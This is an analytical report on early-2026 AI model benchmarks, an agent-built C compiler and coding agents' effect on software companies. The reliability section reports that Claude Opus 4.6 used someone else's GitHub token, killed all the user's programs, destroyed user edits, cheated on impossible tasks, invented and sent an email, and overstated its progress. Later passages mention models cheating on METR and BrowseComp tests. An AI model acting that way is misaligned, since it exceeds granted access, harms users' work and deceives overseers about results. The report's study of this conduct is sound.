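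Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better than GPT-5.3-Codex at office documents, though the evidence is weak and indirect. GPT-5.3-Codex equalled GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's test, and GPT-5.2 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's test. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first at launch, but that ranking did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out minutes later and was not yet available through the API.

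### Financial research

Finance Agent, a public benchmark from the testing company Vals AI, tests models on researching the reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Vals AI ran the test itself, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.7%, the best result at the time. OpenAI's best model on the test, GPT-5.1, scored 56.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 55.2%.

That is a lead of 4 points, but almost four in ten answers are still wrong. An analyst could use such a model for a first draft but would have to check the figures, which reduces the saving.

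Anthropic also wrote its own test, Real-World Finance, with about 50 tasks from investment banks, investment funds and company finance departments. Around 80% require spreadsheets, such as a model of a company's future cash flows, and the rest require slides or documents. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than any earlier Claude model. No outsider had validated the test, and Anthropic warned that the results might need human review before use. It also noted that the test allows only one attempt, whereas most analysts go back and forth with the model. This could make the model look worse than it is in practice.

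### Finding and using text in a very long prompt

MRCR v2 measures context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context gets longer. The test gives the model a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests and asks it to reproduce the response to one of them, such as the fourth poem about a certain subject. The hardest version has eight of these similar items, called needles.

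With prompts of roughly half a million to a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%. In its announcement, Anthropic compared this with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from its cheaper line. It did not include Claude Opus 4.5 in the comparison, and no earlier Opus model had a million-token window. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash 32.6%.

On shorter prompts of up to about 256,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93%. GPT-5.2 scored 63.9% in tests by the independent site Context Arena and 70% in OpenAI's own tests. Outsiders could not repeat Anthropic's million-token test exactly because some prompts were slightly too long for the public version of the model. On those that fit, the model scored within a point of the published result.

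Programmers need more than retrieval from a long context window. In GraphWalks, the prompt describes a large network of points with meaningless names, and the model has to trace connections through it. In one version, the model must find every point exactly a given number of steps from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.1 out of 100 on this version with prompts of about 256,000 tokens, and 38.7 when Anthropic included the million-token prompts.

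The model could find a given passage in a million tokens fairly reliably, which MRCR tests, but it was much worse at following a chain of links through them, which GraphWalks tests. Understanding a big program is more like GraphWalks than MRCR, because a change in one file can affect others several steps away.

### METR's time horizons

METR tries to express a model's ability as a length of time. It estimates how long a skilled person would take to do each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt each task several times.

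A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If h is the 50% horizon and t is the time a person needs for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is:

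1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's results imply a β of about 0.6, which makes the curve shallow. The formula gives the model about an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task and about 40% on a 24-hour task.

akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's first estimates: 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a record, and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, just below the 6.6 hours of GPT-5.2. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had inflated the horizons of the strongest models. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is just under 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.2 fell to 5.9 hours, with an interval of 3.3 to 13.6 hours. The corrected estimate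 and interval for GPT-5.3-Codex are probably much the same, since its first estimate was almost identical.

These intervals overlap, but the differences between models are generally significant, according to a member of METR's staff in the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post that criticised the intervals. The hours themselves are very uncertain, mostly because of the choice of tasks. All the models faced the same tasks, though, so a different set would tend to raise or lower their results together.

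The result looks odd given that GPT-5.3-Codex was ahead on Terminal-Bench. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, which is a more likely explanation than the harness. OpenAI's models may do better in Codex than in METR's own harness, but METR had tried Codex and Claude Code and found no significant difference, according to a comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that a few tasks can move the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by hours. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's set, the model's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did extremely well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

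Another problem is that the formula can only account for failures on very easy tasks by making the whole curve shallower, which raises its estimate for long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed such easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results were now better.

METR's estimates of how long people need for the tasks are also rough, and the longest are probably too high. Correcting them might reduce the model's horizon by another 25% to 40%, although METR was very unsure how large the reduction would be.

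Counting solved tasks avoids some of these problems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher noted that the set had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. Being able to do a day's programming even some of the time was a real advance, whatever the model's exact time horizon.

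### Evidence on reliability

A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs more than a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which it expects a model to succeed four times in five. This was about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, 66 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 was therefore much smaller than on the 50% measure, where its horizon was twice as long.

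Anthropic's system card reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took reckless steps to finish a job during trials inside the company. When it needed to log in to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, it searched for an access token and used one that it knew belonged to somebody else, instead of asking the user to log in. When it thought a program it had started was broken, it shut down all of the user's programs. It also destroyed changes a user had already made to some code, a fault that OpenAI had tried to train out of GPT-5.3-Codex.

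Anthropic tested this tendency by giving the model impossible tasks. In programming, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated to get a passing result in 50% of cases, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.5. When told not to cheat and to report any task that could not be done, Opus 4.6 cheated in 23% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 35%. In desktop programs, the new model behaved worse than its predecessors. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes made up the contents and sent the message itself, and telling it not to do such things did not stop it.

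False reports of success may be the most expensive fault for a business, because nobody knows to look for the error. Anthropic's evidence on this fault conflicts. In a sample of real conversations from late January, Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely than Claude Opus 4.5 to misstate how much of the work it had done. But when Anthropic had both models redo conversations in which older models had made this mistake, Claude Opus 4.6 made it less often and also invented fewer facts.

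Claude Opus 4.6 improved more clearly in ordinary programming. Across more than a hundred realistic scenarios, it read files more carefully, caught more hidden bugs and was more cautious about commands that could destroy data. The scenarios also confirmed that it tends to spend too long on simple jobs. A Claude model graded the scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledged that its staff, under time pressure, had relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the testing software. Anthropic thought the risk to the results was small.

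Tests that give the model access to the web have a further weakness, because the answers may be online. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find. Anthropic first reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered 83.97% correctly. In March an improved check for cheating found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and Anthropic lowered the score to 83.73%. The score for a team of agents fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A similar check lowered the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, from 53.1% to 53.0%. These corrections did not change any ranking. The test differs more from everyday use in its budget, since Anthropic let the single agent use up to 10 million tokens on each BrowseComp question, though most needed far fewer.

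### What the tests leave out of paid work

Nearly all of these tasks come with complete instructions, the necessary files and a definition of success set in advance. An employee often has to find out what a colleague wants, or know why the company did something a certain way years ago. The people METR times also lack such knowledge, so METR compares its tasks to the work of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the system would often be faster.

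METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic check grades it. Its time horizons apply mainly to software, and it expects the figures for other kinds of work to differ enormously.

Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace a remote junior researcher or engineer. None thought it could with the tools then available or expected soon, although some thought a powerful enough harness might make it possible. The survey was small and not independent, but the respondents knew the model well and had no obvious reason to play it down.

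Investors in software companies worried that customers would stop paying for the programs they rented, and none of the scores measures how likely that was. A benchmark can show that an agent fixes a bug or prepares a spreadsheet, but it does not measure whether a company could use such an agent to build its own payroll system and keep it running for years.

### The scores in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have each since released several models stronger than these two, so the February scores are mainly useful as a record of what customers and investors could have known at the time. In October, Metavert read METR's figures as placing the two models among those released just before and after them.

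| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
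| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 held METR's record for the 50% horizon until METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, had a longer 80% horizon. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview more than doubled the 80% horizon too, so the small gain in dependable work in February was followed by a large one about two months later.

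METR can no longer measure the time horizons of the newest models well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and it warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated a horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of the three a sound measurement.

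## Software built by agents working for days

Anthropic and OpenAI also gave their new models projects far longer than most benchmark tasks. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in about two weeks, and GPT-5.3-Codex developed two browser games. The compiler is more informative because Anthropic published the code and outside programmers started testing it at once.

### How 16 agents wrote a compiler

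A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. An assembler then turns those instructions into binary code, and a linker joins the separate files into one working program. Most operating systems and databases are written in C. GCC, the standard free C compiler, dates from 1987, and thousands of people have contributed to it.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes his experiment. He asked the agents for a new compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He specified a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

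The arrangement was cruder than the agent teams in Claude Code, with no lead agent and no messages between agents. Each agent had its own copy of the code. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder, and had to choose a different task if another agent had already claimed that one. When it finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, sent the result back and deleted the file. A loop then started a new session. Each session began with an empty context window and no knowledge of the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed progress notes for the next session.

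Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. They produced about 100,000 lines of code, at about 20 cents a line. Carlini called the total a fraction of what it would cost to do the work personally, let alone with a team. But it leaves out Carlini's own time, most of which went into the tests.

### The tests that guided them

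An agent left alone tries to pass whatever tests it is given, so Carlini thought the tests had to be nearly perfect. Carlini collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that tried to build well-known open-source programs, and added tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks to block such changes. The agents would also spend hours running tests if nobody stopped them, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of the tests.

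With hundreds of separate tests to pass, 16 agents could easily find different things to fix. The Linux kernel was harder to divide, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files in that selection were fine. If it failed, the test could recompile some of them with GCC and try again, which narrowed down the faulty ones. This let the agents look for different bugs in different files.

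The finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites. It could compile several major databases, the video game Doom, and a working Linux for three processor families. Claude Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The two models score almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, so that benchmark did not measure a difference that mattered for this project.

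Carlini acknowledged several faults in the compiler. It needed GCC to compile the code that starts Linux on Intel and AMD processors, because its own version took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker were still buggy, and the demonstration video used GCC's. The programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix some of these faults, but the fixes often broke something else.

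### What outside programmers found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler failed on the example in Anthropic's instructions, "hello world", a beginner's program that only prints a greeting. In *Fix #1*, figitaki (2026) traced the failure to the fixed list of folders where the compiler looked for some standard files. The list covered only GCC versions 10 to 14, and the newest Linux systems had GCC 15. The agents' tests had presumably never run on such a system.

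*CCC vs GCC* (2026), published on 8 February, describes a larger trial. Claude's compiler compiled all 2,844 C files in the tester's version of the Linux kernel without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. This failure is probably compatible with Carlini's success, because his demonstration relied on GCC's assembler and linker, while the tester used GCC only for the start-up code and for files already in assembly language.

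The same tester compiled SQLite, a widely used database program. The compiled program answered every query correctly, but it took two hours and six minutes to run a set of 42 operations, against 10.3 seconds when compiled by GCC with optimisation turned off. The often-repeated figure of 737 times slower comes from this test. That average is misleading because a single query took up all but two or three minutes of the total. Without that query the slowdown would be something like 10 to 20 times, and adding 100,000 rows to the database took only 1.7 times as long.

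*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) shows part of the reason in a function that adds two numbers. The numbers arrive in the processor's registers, its fastest storage, but the compiled program copies them to memory and back before adding them. On most of the small programs in that comparison, the results matched GCC's exactly. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical review with real measurements, used eight programs from a standard set of processor tests and found an average speed loss of more than 70%. One of the eight kept crashing on an Arm processor.

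A compiler can produce a wrong program without warning, which is more dangerous than producing a slow one. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that find such errors by generating random programs, investigated this in March. An earlier trial had found wrong results for 14 of 101 programs from one of these tools and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to GPT-5.3-Codex to fix, with no other guidance except access to good compilers for comparison. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each tool revealed no further errors.

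OpenAI's model had repaired software that Anthropic's model wrote, and had done it well by the only measure Regehr applied. Regehr could not tell whether the repairs were good in any other sense: "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." The bugs were elementary ones that a serious compiler would not contain. Regehr thought many programmers could not have built a compiler this capable in six months, but that people who work on production compilers would not find it useful even as a prototype.

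In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026), who created GCC's main rivals, LLVM and Clang, read the code and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. It followed textbook designs and contained nothing new. Some choices seemed designed to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and Lattner expected the compiler to do badly outside its test suite. Regehr's result is evidence against the stronger worry that the design only worked on its own tests, at least for the parts of C that the random programs cover, because 11 small repairs would not have fixed such a design.

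Anthropic never offered the compiler as a product. Anthropic's *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, the project's front page, has one paragraph written by a human, which advises people not to use the code and warns that Claude's documentation may be false. Claude wrote the rest of the page, which reports later progress, including passing all 237 of the PostgreSQL database's regression tests without GCC's assembler or linker.

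### Games, training runs and Cowork

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a prepared set of instructions for making web games and followed up with generic prompts such as "fix the bug" or "improve the game". Over millions of tokens, the model worked on a diving game and a new version of a racing game that OpenAI had shown with the Codex app three days earlier. Anyone could play the games and see that they worked. But the announcement doesn't include the cost, the number of prompts or any failed attempts. "Improve the game" is also an easy instruction to follow, because almost any addition satisfies it and a mistake costs nobody money.

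OpenAI says it also used Codex for work closer to that of an ordinary company. Researchers used it to monitor and debug the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, and engineers used it to adapt the harness and find out why the system was reusing so little stored text. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of processors to match traffic. One data scientist used it to build new data pipelines and chart test results in more detail than OpenAI's standard dashboard tools allowed. Companies pay Tableau and its competitors for dashboards, so this is a small example of an agent doing a job for which a customer might otherwise subscribe to software. OpenAI described the effect as a "powerful acceleration" but published no measurement of it. Few customers have staff who know the model as well as OpenAI's do.

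Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, said that Claude Code had written "all" of Claude Cowork, and Felix Rieseberg, who worked on Cowork, said the job took a week and a half, according to Axios' *Anthropic's viral new work tool wrote itself* (2026). The staff spent more time deciding what the product should do and how to structure it than writing code.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* adds that the team already had prototypes and that Claude Code supplied much of the foundation. The team therefore spent the week and a half mostly on a new interface for an existing program, and the result was an unpolished preview, though that is still fast. Cowork came out on 12 January, before Claude Opus 4.6 was on sale.

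### From a compiler to a payroll system

A compiler is an unusually suitable project for agents because C has a published standard and decades of tests, and GCC can supply the correct output for most programs. A payroll system, by contrast, has to follow tax law, employment contracts and old agreements with groups such as night-shift workers, and much of that may exist only in somebody's memory.

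An agent can help collect such requirements. Forrester's *When Code Is Free, What's Left To Sell?* describes a 70-person hardware company whose personnel manager explained her work to Claude in a two-hour interview. Claude turned her description into a list of tasks for Codex, and 48 hours later the company had a working system for things like attendance, leave and onboarding. However, an interview only covers what the manager remembers to mention.

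A company replacing its payroll program has one good reference, the old program. It can run both for a few months and compare the payslips. After it cancels the old program's subscription, it has nothing to compare the new one with when the tax rules change.

Security is harder to test than payslips, because a program with a security flaw can pass every check and give correct results for years. Carlini, whose job was once to break into companies' products to find their weaknesses, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never personally verified. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, pointed out that a company has "no vendor to sue" if customer data leaks from a program it built itself.

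Work on a large existing system also goes more slowly than the demonstrations suggest. LG CNS, the computer services company of South Korea's LG Group, used Claude Code to move a 20-year-old system to a new one. The move took seven months and cost about half as much as a conventional rebuild, according to Anthropic's *LG CNS modernizes 20-year-old enterprise systems with Claude*. Anthropic published this success story to promote its own product, so the typical saving is probably smaller.

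### Companies that replaced purchased software

Some small companies have nevertheless dropped well-known products. Laura Bratton, in *How Small Firms Use Claude to Quit Salesforce*, reported on several of them for The Information in July 2026. At least five companies with 20 to 70 employees had ended contracts with Salesforce or its rival HubSpot in the previous six months, according to a Chinese account of the report, Li's *美国小企业掀起Salesforce“退订潮”，用AI自建软件大幅压缩成本*. It gives details of four. (Replit and Lovable are services that make applications from a description.)

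| Company | Employees | Software it dropped | Built with | Reported saving or old price | New running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenleaf Management, property | About 55 | Salesforce, Entrata, Yardi | Replit, Claude Code | Saves about $100,000 a year | About $300 a month |
| Seattle Seawolves, rugby | 70 | Salesforce, AXS ticketing | Claude Code | Saved about $100,000 | Not reported |
| Atonom, AI agents | 45 | Salesforce | Lovable | Paid $40,000 a year | $1,200 a year (expected) |
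| Hank AI, medical software | 24 | Salesforce | Claude Code | Paid $40,000 a year | About $500 a year (expected) |

These were systems of record that held customer data, so the cases go beyond minor tools. The new running costs are less convincing, because they seem to leave out labour. Four of the Seawolves' engineers spent four months on the team's application. If they worked on it full time and each cost the team $75,000 a year, building it used up the whole $100,000. But purchased software needs labour too. Greenleaf had employed one full-time person and an outside consultant just to look after its Salesforce account.

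The Seawolves' revenue rose by about 25% after the season began in March, but a sports team's revenue can rise for many reasons. The trade site Salesforce Ben warned that Atonom's story first came from Lovable, which sold Atonom the tool. Lovable promised "no functionality lost" but conceded that the replacement lacked some of what Salesforce and HubSpot offer.

That concession explains much of the low price. A company can rebuild only the features it uses, which is far easier than rebuilding the whole product. The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* makes this distinction after describing the replacement of a tool for displaying testimonials. The author thought a service that keeps a customer compliant or sends alerts would be much harder to give up.

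Atonom and Hank AI both left Salesforce in January, so they made the decision without the February models. Even these early leavers had been without Salesforce for only about six months by the time of Bratton's report. EMARKETER's *Custom AI-coded apps help small firms trim SaaS expenses* cautioned that the savings may fade if a company struggles to maintain its own code, and six months is too short to tell whether that will happen.

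Replacing single tools may be fairly common. In a survey by Retool (2026), 35% of respondents had replaced at least one rented program with a custom-built one. But Retool sells software for building such programs, and LeadDev described the 817 respondents as Retool's customers, who are more likely than most companies to build their own.

The French drug maker Sanofi, which has about 75,000 employees, has one of the more ambitious plans among large companies. It is cutting back its use of ServiceNow and building agents with the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor for jobs such as handling reports of faulty equipment. It wants these agents to take over 80% of the work that ServiceNow, other programs and outsourcing firms now do, saving at least $10 million a year. Sanofi's chief digital officer, Emmanuel Frenehard, admitted to considerable resistance from its technology staff, according to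 Li. Sanofi is still buying some software for the project, from a start-up called Elementum, and it keeps the data with Snowflake, which rents out databases.

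## Why coding agents might weaken software companies, and why they might not

Coding agents could cost a software company money in several ways. Customers could replace its product with a program they build themselves, as Atonom and Hank AI did when they dropped Salesforce. They could also keep the product but pay for fewer seats, or let agents do the work in it, leaving the vendor to supply little more than storage. Rivals could release cheap copies. An argument against one of these dangers often doesn't apply to the others. For example, a hospital that would never write its own payroll system may still need fewer seats in the one it rents.

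### Fewer employees need fewer seats

If agents let a customer do the same work with fewer people, the customer cancels seats, even if it is happy with the software. Suppose a customer pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 seats, or $1.2 million a year. If it cuts 20% of the seats, the vendor loses $240,000 a year and would have to raise the monthly price to $125 a seat to recover it.

The vendor could also charge for what the agents do. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, charges $0.99 each time its agent Fin resolves a customer's question. At that price, about 20,200 resolved questions a month would replace the lost $20,000, or roughly five per working day for each of the 200 people who left. Most support staff handle more than that, so the vendor could earn more than before.

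Optimists about software argue that a vendor that charges for finished work could compete for the money its customers spend on wages as well as their software budgets. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026), a blog post on the sell-off, cites the venture capitalist Alex Rampell, who put spending on enterprise software at about $350 billion and the market for white-collar services at about $6 trillion.

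However, the new revenue is less profitable, because an extra seat costs the vendor almost nothing, while every answer from an agent uses computing power. If running the agent takes 40 cents of each dollar in fees, the vendor needs about $33,000 a month in fees to replace the profit on $20,000 of seats. *The Headless Firm* (2026) makes the related point that flat subscriptions lose margin when customers use AI features heavily.

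Charging by result also requires a result that both sides can count. Gupta, who works at the payments company Stripe, looked for the published prices of 75 AI products in September 2026. The few that charged by result were all in customer service, where buyer and seller can check whether a question was resolved. A finished result is harder to define for a planning or design tool. Established products such as GitHub Copilot and Notion still charged per seat and had added usage charges.

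Vendors will be unable to replace some of the old revenue because it came from seats nobody was using. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren’t killing SaaS*, compared the industry to gyms, whose best customers are often those who pay but don't come. If half of the 200 cancelled seats belonged to people who never logged in, those people left no work that a vendor could bill an agent for doing. Kahn noted that vendors were already changing their pricing. Salesforce offered unlimited use of Agentforce for a fixed price, and ServiceNow was moving to consumption-based charges for some of its agents. Kahn expected all this to slow growth and reduce margins, but not to cause a collapse.

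Vendors could grow more slowly without losing any existing seats. Goldman Sachs spent six months developing agents with Anthropic for trade accounting and taking on new clients. According to a CNBC report that Kahn summarised, the bank wanted to keep headcount down as its business grew and did not plan job cuts in the near term. If all of a vendor's customers did this, the vendor would keep its present revenue but no longer sell the extra seats that used to come with their new hires.

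### Customers build instead of buying

A coding agent makes the first version of a program cheap, but a customer has to compare the whole cost of each option. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out what belongs on each side:

Cost of buying = subscription + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

Cost of building = writing + checking + moving the data + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failures

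Customers also put some value on convenience, trust and other things that are hard to price. Coding agents clearly reduce the cost of writing software, but Malo and colleagues treat the agents' effect on checking, maintenance and failures as an open question.

Whether agents also reduce upkeep matters because writing a program is the smaller part of its total cost. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites a common rule of thumb that running, maintaining and improving a program accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. Suppose a program costs 30 to write and 70 to keep going. If agents cut the writing cost by 90% and change nothing else, the total falls from 100 to 73. If they also halve the cost of upkeep, the total falls to 38.

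The rule of thumb comes from books and studies published between 1980 and 2002, when people wrote all the code. It counts improvements, such as new features, as upkeep. Agents are good at adding features, so they can probably save more than the rule seems to suggest. Klotz expected a moderate saving on upkeep, partly offset by new costs for running AI models and checking their output.

A vendor also spreads its costs over many customers. If a feature costs $1 million to develop and 1,000 customers share the bill, each pays $1,000, while a company developing it alone would pay the full $1 million. But if agents cut the cost to $10,000, sharing saves each customer only $9,990, and some will prefer to build exactly the feature they want. Vendors can use the same agents, and Klotz thought they would spend most of the savings on better products and pass on little in lower prices.

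For large companies, the main obstacle is probably responsibility. Klotz pointed out that the makers of coding tools disclaim liability for the code, so the customer bears the cost of any failure. In regulated industries such as finance and medical devices, the customer must also produce documentation that established vendors have spent years preparing. Kahn argued that a manufacturer does not want to run its own business software, because that would still take money and scarce engineers even if agents did most of the work.

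Rob Thomas, IBM's chief commercial officer, made a similar argument after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that banks still use. He argued that translating the code is the easy part, and that the customer also depends on the databases, security and hardware that make the system reliable. ARPU's newsletter *SaaSpocalypse and the "Shoot First" Trade*, which quotes Thomas at length, says investors treated software as if it were only code. Thomas was defending IBM's own products, but the payroll and compiler examples support the general point.

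Klotz concluded that building software makes most sense for simple utilities and for custom programs that set a company apart from its competitors, while regulated and critical systems should mostly stay with vendors. Klotz relied on economic theory and earlier studies, and collected no new data on what companies did. Gartner, a technology research firm, similarly expected custom-built software to replace at most 30% of the functions in an organisation's packaged applications by 2030, according to Rimini Street's *Enterprise Applications 2030*. Most packaged software would stay in use, but a vendor that lost close to 30% would be in serious trouble.

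None of these replies covers a customer that only threatens to build its own software. Suppose it pays $40,000 a year and could build and run a good enough replacement for $30,000, all costs included. The vendor may have to cut its price by up to a quarter to keep the contract, so it loses revenue even though the customer never writes any code. Malo and colleagues thought vendors might feel this pressure on prices first, before they lost any sales.

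### Agents do the work and the application becomes a data store

An agent that can look up and change a record has little need for menus and dashboards designed for people. IT Channel Oxygen's *Which 5 vendors are being tipped amid ‘software apocalypse’?* (2026) quotes Georgina O'Toole and Simon Baxter of the research firm TechMarketView, who wrote that per-seat pricing "breaks down when AI agents can perform tasks without users logging into applications".

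If agents do the work in the application, a customer can cancel seats without cutting staff. Suppose the company with 1,000 seats keeps every employee, but only 100 of them need accounts to check the agents' work. Its bill drops from $1.2 million a year to $120,000, although all its records are still in the vendor's database.

Gartner (2026) calls this "agentic arbitrage". In July it estimated that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications, roughly a fifth of the total, would be exposed by 2030, but it did not explain the calculation in its announcement. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites a figure of up to $500 billion from the consulting firm AlixPartners, so these estimates are very rough.

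Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software "the most illogical thing in the world". He asked whether an intelligent robot would use existing tools or reinvent them, and said, "The answer, obviously, is to use tools." The South African news site TechCentral reported the remarks on 4 February. Kahn agreed that Claude Cowork relies on business software to do its tasks. Constellation Research's *The Enterprise Realities that SaaSpocalypse Doesn’t Understand* compared general AI models to Excel, which most organisations use for important work without giving up the larger systems underneath.

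Huang argues persuasively that the software will survive, but his argument gives little indication of how much customers will pay for it, since a company can use a database all day and pay very little. The comparison with Excel has a similar weakness, because people who used Excel still needed their own accounts in the main system.

Vendors can defend themselves better by controlling access to the data. They decide which agents may connect and what those agents may do, and they can charge for access. In the example above, the vendor loses $90,000 a month. If the agents perform a million actions a month, a charge of 9 cents per action would recover the full amount.

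The customer is more likely to pay that if leaving is hard. PitchBook, a financial data company, described replacing a system of record as "effectively open-heart surgery". Agents may not make replacement much easier, because according to Klotz they are weak at moving old systems with undocumented rules and connections. A tool for writing marketing text or making simple charts holds less of the customer's history, so its vendor has less bargaining power.

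The vendor also has to make its software useful to agents. In April Gartner (2026) predicted that the margins of companies that merely attach AI to old products would shrink by up to 80% by 2030. It expected some of these companies to close off their data to keep control, but thought carefully managed access would serve them better. A customer that pays for both Salesforce and Claude would presumably object if Salesforce kept Claude out.

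Anthropic, OpenAI and the software companies all want to supply the program that directs the agents. OpenAI launched Frontier for this purpose. Kahn thought the established vendors might be right that their security experience and hold on the data gave them an advantage, but thought they would have to prove it before OpenAI or Anthropic could do the job equally well. Even if the vendors keep their existing business, customers may choose Claude Cowork over an upgrade to Agentforce, and the vendors were counting on such upgrades for growth.

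### Cheap coding brings new competitors

A start-up can now write software in weeks that once took a large team years. Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products, including Photoshop, Notion and the programming tool Postman, and searched for free open-source alternatives. They found 575, a third of which dated from after February 2025, when Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code. The total is an upper limit because an automatic screen picked some of them by keyword.

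One example is the Craft suite, 12 open-source programs meant as alternatives to products such as Photoshop, Word, Excel and AutoCAD. In 12 days in the autumn of 2026, it grew to 2.6 million lines of code. At least 61% of the recorded changes credited an AI as co-author, most often Claude Opus 5.5. However, in its own plans, the project described all 12 programs as early test versions and rated the typical one 50% ready for real work.

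Besides writing the program, a new competitor has to find customers, win their trust and support them for years. Many of the newer alternatives may not last that long. In a small sample, those from after ChatGPT's release had a median of 4 contributors, compared with 167 for older ones, though the older projects had more time to attract them. Coding agents also threaten the newcomer, because someone else can use them to copy a product that took two weeks to build. According to *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, venture capitalists had largely stopped funding ordinary SaaS start-ups, which would leave established vendors with fewer well-financed rivals.

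These replies are weaker against Anthropic and OpenAI. Nolan reported that Anthropic already had more than 300,000 business customers, so it did not have to build a sales network from nothing. Anthropic also makes the model that many rival products run on, which is why its legal plug-in frightened investors.

Even a well-known AI company may struggle to sell what Thomson Reuters sells. ARPU's newsletter described Westlaw, the Thomson Reuters legal database, as "decision insurance", because a company lawyer who makes a mistake after consulting the standard source can defend the decision, while one who relied on a chatbot may be dismissed. The argument is a good one for Westlaw but weaker for workflow software such as CoCounsel, which customers buy mainly to save time.

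### Why share prices can fall before profits do

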